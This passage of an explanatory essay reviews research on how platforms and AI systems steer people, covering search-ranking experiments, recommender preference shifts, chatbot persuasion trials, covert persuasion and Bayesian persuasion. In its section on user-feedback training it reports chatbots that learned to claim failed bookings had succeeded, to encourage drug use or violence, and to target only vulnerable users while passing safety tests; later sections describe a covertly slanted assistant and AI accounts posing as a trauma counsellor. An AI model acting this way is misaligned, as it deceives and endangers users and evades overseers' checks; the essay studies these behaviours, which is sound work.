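Suppose L = 1 and the service is worth 10 to its users. If the outside option is worth 4, Δγ is 6 and P can be at most 12. If someone improves the outside option to 9, Δγ falls to 1 and the ceiling on P falls to 2. At 10, the operator has no power left. The operator can raise the ceiling by improving its own service. If the service's value rises from 10 to 14 while the outside option stays at 9, the ceiling rises from 2 to 10, so people may become easier to steer simply because the service has become more useful to them.

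Direct competition has an even stronger effect. Hardt and colleagues modelled two firms that offer the same service and accept users who meet a minimum standard. Users choose the firm with the lower standard, so the firms undercut each other until neither can go lower without making a loss. A firm that then raised its standard would lose its users and change nobody's behaviour, so P is zero for both firms. This resembles Bertrand competition in economics, where two sellers of identical goods competing on price are enough to eliminate profit.

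### Where the model may fail

Hardt and colleagues point out that if firms collude, their powers add up to those of a monopoly. They add that firms might have a reason to collude if the same investors own large stakes in all of them. A government can produce the same result by giving every firm the same order.

Users may lose contacts, records and habits by switching services. If the alternative is worth 9 and those losses amount to 5, the alternative is effectively worth 4, and the ceiling in the example goes back up from 2 to 12. The two-firm result assumes that users lose nothing by switching and regard the services as perfect substitutes.

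Users may also not know the firms' rules, though in the model they compare both and choose the better one. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) examines institutions that strategically disclose, approximate or obscure their predictive models, so that people respond to a different model from the one that decides their case. Competition cannot deter firms from using a rule that nobody can see. People are also less calculating than they are in the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that models of this kind predict abrupt jumps in behaviour that often do not match what researchers observe.

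More basically, the ceiling applies only to changes that require effort or sacrifice. A creator who adds five minutes to a video has to do extra work, but a reader who clicks the first search result instead of the second does not. When a change requires almost none, L becomes so large that 2LΔγ no longer limits anything. The two-firm proof also requires L to be finite. The theory is therefore more reassuring about demands that people would notice and resent than about the order of a list.

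People also react to one another, and a platform can exploit this by choosing who sees whose posts. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that wants to bring collective action, such as turnout at a protest, to a target level. Users care about what others will do but cannot see the network the platform has chosen. In the model, showing more of the "high-type" users, roughly those most inclined to act, raises participation, and showing more of the "low-type" users lowers it. Two extreme network designs set the upper and lower limits of the platform's influence. Between those limits, the platform cares about the mix of information in circulation but not about who receives it. A regulator could therefore change who sees what, perhaps to protect particular users, without giving the platform a reason to resist, but the platform would still reach its target.

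### Measuring the power of position

Researchers can establish a minimum for performative power without knowing everything an operator could do, because it must be at least as large as the effect of any one change they measure. Hardt and colleagues applied this to an earlier study by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who had compared search advertisements that only just won the first slot with others that only just missed it. The second slot averaged about 233 clicks per 10,000 views, and the first brought 48 more, an increase of about 21%. A seller would care about that increase, but more than 97% of viewers did not click the advertisement in either slot.

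Position matters far more for ordinary search results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that took about 40 milliseconds to randomly rearrange people's real Google and Bing results before the page appeared. Over five months, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

| Change to the Google page | Effect on the result that Google had ranked first |
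|---|---|
| Moved down one place | Share of clicks falls from 43% to 24% |
| Moved down two places | Share of clicks falls by 27 percentage points |
| Shopping box added (on searches that normally have one) | Loses 23% of its clicks |
| Moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping box added (same searches) | Loses 66% of its clicks |

Whichever result was at the top got the most clicks, but relevance still seemed to matter, because the result that Google had ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did there. The researchers recruited the participants through personal contacts, so the group does not represent all Google users. But the European Commission had found an effect of similar size in British data when a result moved two places.

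The Commission collected that evidence for a competition case. In 2017 it fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services and showing its own in a prominent box, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate how much such conduct could affect a rival's search traffic. Suppose 80% of the rival's search visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive when the rival is among the top two results, and demotion removes about 53% of those clicks (the 66% above, reduced by a fifth because the effect is weaker in second place). Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's search traffic.

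There is also some evidence that this power has a limit. In an initial test round of the browser extension, no one seemed to notice the small changes. But a similar experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because the results had become noticeably worse for users. An operator that pushes poor results too hard gives its users a reason to leave. A click on a search page is also a quick, low-stakes choice, so these numbers don't measure how far ranking affects what people believe or how they vote.

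### Steering that nobody intended

In the Google case, someone decided to change the page. A system can also learn to steer people because its designers trained it to maximise something that steering happens to increase.

Suppose a video service has 20 clips about pottery and thousands about football. A pottery fan watches for 20 minutes a day, but would watch for an hour if she came to like football. To change her taste, the service would have to show her football for a month, during which she would watch only 10 minutes a day. A recommender system that maximises viewing over a year will do this, unlike one that maximises today's viewing, because it loses 300 minutes in the first month and gains 13,400 over the other eleven. It can do so without being instructed to change anyone's tastes, since it only has to find, by trial and error, which sequences of clips lead to more viewing.

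In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences drift with what they see. They compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for long-term results. Both drove users' preferences towards a single point, though the short-sighted one did so less strongly, so a ban on long-term goals would not fully solve the problem.

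Carroll and colleagues also scored these shifts, which is difficult because people's tastes change anyway. They estimated how each user's preferences would have developed with randomly chosen content, and how much the user would have valued the recommended items with those preferences. On this kind of measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system with a built-in penalty for shifting preferences. The penalised system still kept users engaged. But the researchers had built the drift into their simulated users, so the experiment shows what a recommender would do if real people's preferences drifted in the same way. They acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind real recommenders have.

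Chatbots trained on user approval can develop more alarming habits. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk with users simulated by other language models, and repeatedly retrained it to favour the kinds of replies that got a thumbs-up over those that got a thumbs-down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. It also learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or violence and wanted encouragement.

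In a further test, only some users, the vulnerable ones, rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while treating everyone else properly. Such a system is hard to catch. An inspector who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

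The obvious remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues added safety training, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. They also used another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This worked better, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

Targeting was easier in the experiment than it would be in real life, because the researchers had a language model write backgrounds implying that a user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real people rarely come with such descriptions, though their stored conversations may hold similar clues. The study shows that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation even when nobody intends it, but not how often commercial chatbots manipulate real users this way. It also suggests that an operator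 who wanted to steer people would only have to choose what the system is rewarded for, without inventing the techniques.

### Monopoly or mind control?

The novelist and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow thinks that Zuboff has identified a real danger but misunderstood its cause. In a summary of his book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, reprinted by Boing Boing (2020), he rejects the idea that technology companies have used data to build a "mind-control ray". If people use only one search engine, he argues, its dominance is enough to make them believe its wrong answers. Monopolists also have the money to shape the laws that govern them, and they lock customers in by controlling which software runs on a device and who can repair it. Doctorow still regards surveillance as dangerous, partly because files on people can be used to compromise opponents of those in power. But his main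 remedy is to break up monopolies, which he says Zuboff considers insufficient.

Zuboff still holds that the industry has succeeded in influencing behaviour. *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) gives the 2016 Trump campaign as an example of "remote behavioral actuation", though a campaign's use of a technique does not show how many votes it changed. The same paper lists Apple's and Google's control of digital infrastructure as a further stage of surveillance capitalism, which brings her closer to Doctorow than his summary suggests. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with both in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), writing that surveillance capitalism is incompatible with a free society in its own right and that society's acceptance of monopolies is also extremely damaging.

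Much of the formal evidence supports Doctorow. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the outside option limits an operator's power, and personal data only help the operator reach that limit. If a better alternative made each of the three video makers willing to add just one minute, even perfectly personalised rules would get only one extra minute from each. Market share also matters in the search estimate. If the rival site got 20% of its search visitors from Google instead of 80%, Google could influence about 7% of the site's search traffic rather than 30%, with the same algorithm and user data.

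Zuboff's case is strongest where the model's assumptions fail. Competition limits a firm's steering only if users notice it and care enough to leave, and participants in the search experiment could have switched to another search engine with a few keystrokes. If Google were broken into four search engines, each would be able to steer fewer people but could still reduce a result's clicks by moving it down one place. If all four trained their systems to maximise engagement, they might shift their users' tastes in the same direction without any agreement. Personalisation also increases a firm's power to steer, even if that power has limits, so Zuboff's concern about data does not depend on firms being able to control minds.

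Measuring performative power cannot show whether this kind of influence is manipulation, because a change in behaviour counts the same whether the person was deceived, persuaded or just in a hurry. It could, however, help settle the dispute about causes. If researchers measured a platform's power before and after a serious competitor entered the market, a large fall would support Doctorow's view, and a small one would suggest that the technique itself matters more.

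Competition offers less protection when the operator is a government. Doctorow gives the example of China, which saw that Apple alone decided what could run on an iPhone and ordered it to remove apps that protected users' privacy from the state. Several competing app stores would have made that order harder to enforce, but a government with authority over all of them could have given them all the same order.

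## How far can AI move opinions and actions by conversation?

An operator who wants to keep power has to influence more than clicks. Researchers have run very large trials of how conversation with an AI model affects what people think of a policy, whether they sign a petition, and whom they prefer in an election. The trials mainly measure persuasion rather than manipulation, although some of the reasons the models give are false.

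### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI model or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

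The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's performance, and the debaters chose the ten proposals themselves.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 |
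| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

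Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of humans.

The coaching tool showed the debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement of about 1 point could be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers cut its messages to roughly human length and slowed it to human speed.

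This suggests that the AI's advantage lies in volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Because the limits changed speed and length together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also gives little reason to expect the same advantage in speech, because listeners can't take in 294 words in a second.

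Most of the change faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An operator who relied on single conversations would have to repeat them to maintain the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

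### What makes a model persuasive

Earlier experiments had suggested that information helps AI persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and varied the models' size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user.

| Change | Added shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
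|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |

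The second model in the fourth row works much like the council's travel app. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the opinion shift produced by Llama-3.1-8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot. The technique added less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average.

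More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to supply information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to inform. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the partner had lied. David Rand, a senior author of the 2025 experiments, adds in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument made only of accurate claims can still mislead by what it leaves out.

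The claims would be hard to check during the conversation, because 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. An operator could overwhelm people's judgement this way without using psychological tricks.

People may also resist an AI less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with another person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. People may defend their politics harder than their views on exercise, but the result weakens the case that an "AI" label will put people on their guard.

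### Voters and candidates

People usually hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about particular policies, so elections are a harder test of persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. In all three countries, the conversations changed preferences more than television-style advertisements usually do.

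The American part had more than 2,000 participants. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that talking for about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. However, these points measure preference, not votes, so someone who moves from 20 to 24 will almost certainly still vote for Trump, and only people near the middle are likely to switch.

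Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the trial shows what happens when people have agreed to hear a case. The same article quotes the commentators Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who worry that because models' knowledge varies by subject, they can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful. Voters could then get a slanted debate even if nobody told the models to slant it.

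### From opinions to actions

An operator may care more about what people do than about what they think. The fourth experiment with expert persuaders measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants got a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

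Signing a petition, by contrast, is a public commitment under one's own name. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates. Conversations of about seven minutes increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

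The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the methods raised it by 23.7. Across the strategies, effects on opinion had no detectable correlation with effects on signing. A moderate correlation would have been easy to miss with so few strategies and fairly similar effects on signing, but the first experiment also detected none across 15 combinations of model and instructions.

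The reason may be that the conversations changed opinions and actions in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already had. Political scientists distinguish persuasion from mobilisation, which means getting people to act on views they already hold. This evidence suggests that an operator could use AI to get its supporters to a rally or the polls, but would find it harder to make opponents act against their convictions. The experiments did not test whether AI can talk people out of acting, which is what a government that fears protests would want.

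### Does it help to know the person?

Personalisation made the smallest difference to persuasiveness of any change in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues tried it in three ways. They put the user's initial view and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with facts such as age, gender and party, and used the same facts to predict which reply would be most persuasive. None added more than 1 point. Telling the model to supply information added more than five times as much as personalisation did on average, and required no personal data.

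Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages fitted to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities worked better than unmatched ones. They tested what they call a "manipulation machine", in which AI infers people's personalities from text they have consumed and fits advertisements to them.

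Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, write that most scholars think targeting is persuasive, but that it depends on the disputed assumption that different people respond differently to the same message. If a good argument about housing moves nearly everyone by a similar amount, the operator should send everyone that argument. Even where responses differ, they are hard to predict, as GPT-4's record with psychology experiments showed.

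Cambridge Analytica told clients that it could infer voters' personalities and fit political messages to them. The company claimed in its marketing to have 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. It closed in 2018. In October 2020 Elizabeth Denham, then Britain's Information Commissioner, told Parliament that her investigators had found mostly well-known methods and commonly available technology. They also found that the claim about data points seemed exaggerated and that some people inside the company had doubted how reliable its predictions were. Nobody has shown that messages matched to personality changed the result of the 2016 US presidential election. The misuse of data was real, however, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaches of privacy.

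Personal data is still useful in politics. In the petition experiments, a campaign would have gained the most signatures by talking to people who already agreed, and it needs data to find them. Knowing whom to approach may help more than knowing how to phrase the message. The trials gave models only a few facts about each person, so they can't rule out that an assistant with years of someone's conversations would persuade them better.

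### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments paid people to engage with an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import notes on their preferences from another assistant they already used. After four weeks, once participants were used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks.

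One group kept the ordinary assistant. A second group got an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject at most once, in a sentence or two, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening. A third group used the ordinary assistant and ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into talk about jobs and money.

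The covert assistant moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Converted to the 100-point scale of the other trials, these shifts are about 1 and 12 points, so the open conversation worked about as well as the models that beat the debaters. If the question had been a referendum on $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert assistant by 1, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

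Velez and colleagues explain the gap by noting that people must both receive a message and accept it to be persuaded. A survey experiment guarantees that people receive the message and encourages them to accept it, but a company cannot make its users debate a topic. The covert assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had done so with a third of its users, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject.

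The argument also had little effect on the people who did encounter it. The researchers estimate that it shifted the views of those who heard it because of the secret instructions by 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views didn't change any more. The covert mentions may have been too short to change anyone's mind, since they typically took 54 words, compared with 212 on the subject in the open conversation.

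The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert one's after days or weeks. Open persuasion fades too, as the follow-up of the debater experiments showed. Among people who had an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the covert argument was 0.14, or about two-fifths of the open effect. (People selected themselves into that group by what they talked about, so this is only a rough guide.)

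A smaller experiment on the same platform is more worrying. Before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly favourable to social media for some and balanced for others. The hidden slant moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Such a slant can therefore work once people come to the assistant for that subject, but few people do so for politics. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. In a week with 100 million conversations, that would still be 10,000 requests.

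Users with the covert assistant were more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small (a little over 0.1 standard deviations), and actual use did not fall measurably, but participants were paid to hold ten conversations a week. A real company would have to weigh a modest gain in influence against losing customers, and an outside auditor could catch the company by repeatedly asking its assistant the same questions.

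Even a small effect would be enough for the lesser threat, in which an operator tips one close election. Suppose 40% of voters use an assistant and it moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. The favored candidate's share would rise by 0.4 percentage points and the margin would shift by 0.8 points, more than the winning margin in some elections. Velez and colleagues studied opinions on basic income, which are easier to change, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they steered the model only with written instructions, and a company could also train its model to persuade.

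### Why is there so little sign of it outside the laboratory?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, offers an explanation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that changing a settled view is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $10 million would persuade between 133,000 and 208,000 people instead of 100,000. That is a useful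 saving, but campaigns have gained more by raising more money.

The absence of evidence supports this view less than it seems to, because an effect of a point or two would be hard to detect in ordinary election results. Campaigns made wide use of AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, but nobody knows how many votes these changed. Campaigns may have chosen AI because it makes advertisements cheaply, whether or not they persuade better, and rival advertisements may have cancelled each other out. Measuring the effect would have required a randomised trial that withheld the advertisements from some voters or areas. Trials of conversation can't be used to estimate it, because an advertisement cannot respond to a viewer's objections. In the 2025 experiments, conversations moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

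Linch (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, also doubts that the laboratory results hold elsewhere. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. Linch thinks the donation result in particular may be a poor guide to real giving, because people were deciding about fractions of a pound. Outside the laboratory, though, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly let AI accounts argue on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, where the accounts changed more minds than 98% of users did. Some of the accounts used false identities, such as a trauma counsellor. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so they had already taken the step that Velez and colleagues' users rarely took.

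Linch (2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, and that this would be dangerous even if no argument worked like hypnosis. It would be enough for AI to be substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. Linch's definition of persuasion is also much broader than what the trials tested, and includes long relationships, lies, and changing what people think others believe. For example, generals who each expect all the others to support a coup may then support it themselves. An operator who persuaded a few dozen officials in this way could gain more than one who moved millions of voters by a point. None of the trials tested anything like this, so they give no evidence either way on whether AI can do it.

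AI persuasion would still pose some danger even if people learned to resist every trick. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and also benefits the persuader, and then show them honest evidence. An AI that was very good at finding such bargains could be very persuasive without deceiving anyone. Each person would gain from their own bargains, while the operator would gain from everyone's.

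Companies that build persuasive AI would keep an advantage even if everyone had equal access to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developer can decide which positions the model will argue for. Two rival campaigns using the same model might cancel each other out, but a campaign whose position the developer had ruled out would have to rely on human persuaders, and even world champions lost to the AI in the researchers' experiments.

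## How much power lies in choosing what people see?

An operator can influence people without making arguments of its own, by choosing which posts, articles and search results each person sees, even if everything it shows them is true.

### A judge who is never deceived

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far choosing what people see can sway an audience that reasons perfectly, revising its beliefs in light of evidence exactly as the rules of probability require. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and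 why.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without any investigation the judge acquits everyone, and after a perfect one she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with something cruder. Suppose he checks only whether the defendant's phone was near the scene of the crime. This is true of all 30 guilty defendants, and also of 30 of the 70 innocent ones (3/7 of them), who happen to live nearby. For anyone whose phone was near the scene,

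P(guilty | near) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough, so the judge convicts all 60 and acquits the other 40, who are innocent. She reasons correctly and hears no lies, yet she convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

The evidence also hasn't made her decisions more accurate. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

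The judge's correct reasoning still limits the prosecutor, because her beliefs after the investigation must average out to the 30% she started with (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). He gets the most convictions by making her only as sure as she needs to be to convict, so his maximum is her starting belief divided by the belief she requires, which is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If she required 90% certainty, he could convict at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of defendants, barely more than the 30% who are guilty. Voters are easier to sway than a strict judge, because someone choosing between two candidates only needs to think one is slightly better.

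Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide or distort a finding once he has it. The operator of a news feed has more freedom, because it can bury a story after reading it and its users rarely know how the feed selects stories. But most voters also hear from other sources, whereas the judge hears only from the prosecutor.

### When a rival can answer

Suppose a defence lawyer can order more tests. She has the fingerprints of the 60 suspects checked, and they match only the 30 guilty ones. The judge now knows who is guilty, so the conviction rate falls back to 30%.

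Economists have found that the whole truth often comes out when the people supplying information want opposite things. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) found this in most conflicts where one side's gain is the other's loss. Gentzkow and Kamenica had shown in 2017 that the sides can reveal more when they compete than when they collude. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains that this result requires each side to be able to provide any further information on its own. In practice, each needs access to all the facts, which a defence lawyer who cannot afford a laboratory does not have. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) also notes that the effect of competition depends on what information the sides can use.

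To correct a slanted feed, a newspaper has to know the missing facts and reach the same readers. If those readers find their news through the feed, the feed's operator decides whether they see the correction. A government that censors the press can keep the newspaper from learning the facts and from reaching readers.

### The order of search results

In the browser experiment described earlier, Google's top result lost many of its clicks when it moved down the page. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of results also changes minds. Participants read short descriptions of candidates and said whom they preferred. They then spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine whose top results favoured one candidate, favoured the other, or were mixed, and stated their preference again. The American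 experiments used an Australian election so that participants would start out undecided. The last experiment, in India, recruited undecided voters during the country's 2014 election.

Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This figure measures the growth in a candidate's supporters, not the share of voters who switched. If 100 people start out evenly divided and 10 switch to the favoured candidate, that candidate's supporters increase from 50 to 60, or by 20%. In a later experiment on the order of videos, *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, the increase was 51.5%, equivalent to going from 50 supporters to about 76.

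AlgorithmWatch's *Watching the watchers* objects that the 2015 measure adds up the effects of favouring each candidate in turn, although a real search engine could favour only one at a time. It puts the effect of favouring one candidate at 2% to 4% in the most realistic study. The mock search engine was also an unusually strong treatment, because participants got nearly everything they knew about the candidates from it, just before they answered.

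Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. In the experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, 8.6% noticed it. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication, notes that these people had shifted even further than the rest. Nobody knows why, but they may have read more of the results.

Epstein (2016) went much further in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, claiming that Google had already been determining the outcome of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The experiments cannot support this, because they show only what a biased ranking could do. The claim also requires that Google's real rankings favoured one side and that nothing else offset them. It also depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided, use the search engine and are evenly divided. A ranking that gives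 one candidate a 20-point lead among them moves the overall margin by 2 points, while a 3-point lead moves it by 0.3 points.

### Facebook's experiments

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial that Facebook ran on its users on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Nearly all of them saw a reminder to vote with photos of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 1% saw the reminder without the photos, and another 1% saw no reminder. The reminder without photos had no effect on turnout. According to UC San Diego, the researchers estimated that the version with photos brought out 60,000 more voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Together, that is fewer than six votes per 1,000 users, and most of them come from the estimate of how behaviour spread between friends,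 which is harder to make than the estimate of the direct effect.

The message favoured no party. An operator that showed it only to users likely to support one side could add votes for that side without changing anyone's opinion, and each user would see only an ordinary civic reminder.

Facebook's next famous trial, on mood, removed some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of about 689,000 people for a week in January 2012. The effect was tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. When a Facebook researcher and two academics published this "emotional contagion" study in 2014, the public was angry that Facebook had not asked users for consent.

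For the 2020 presidential election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with outside academics on a larger set of trials. Iyer (2023) summarises several in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave the platforms altogether. They also removed political advertisements for *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

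| What changed | People | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the algorithm's choice | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| A third less content from politically like-minded sources | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected on eight measures |
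| No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | None detected |
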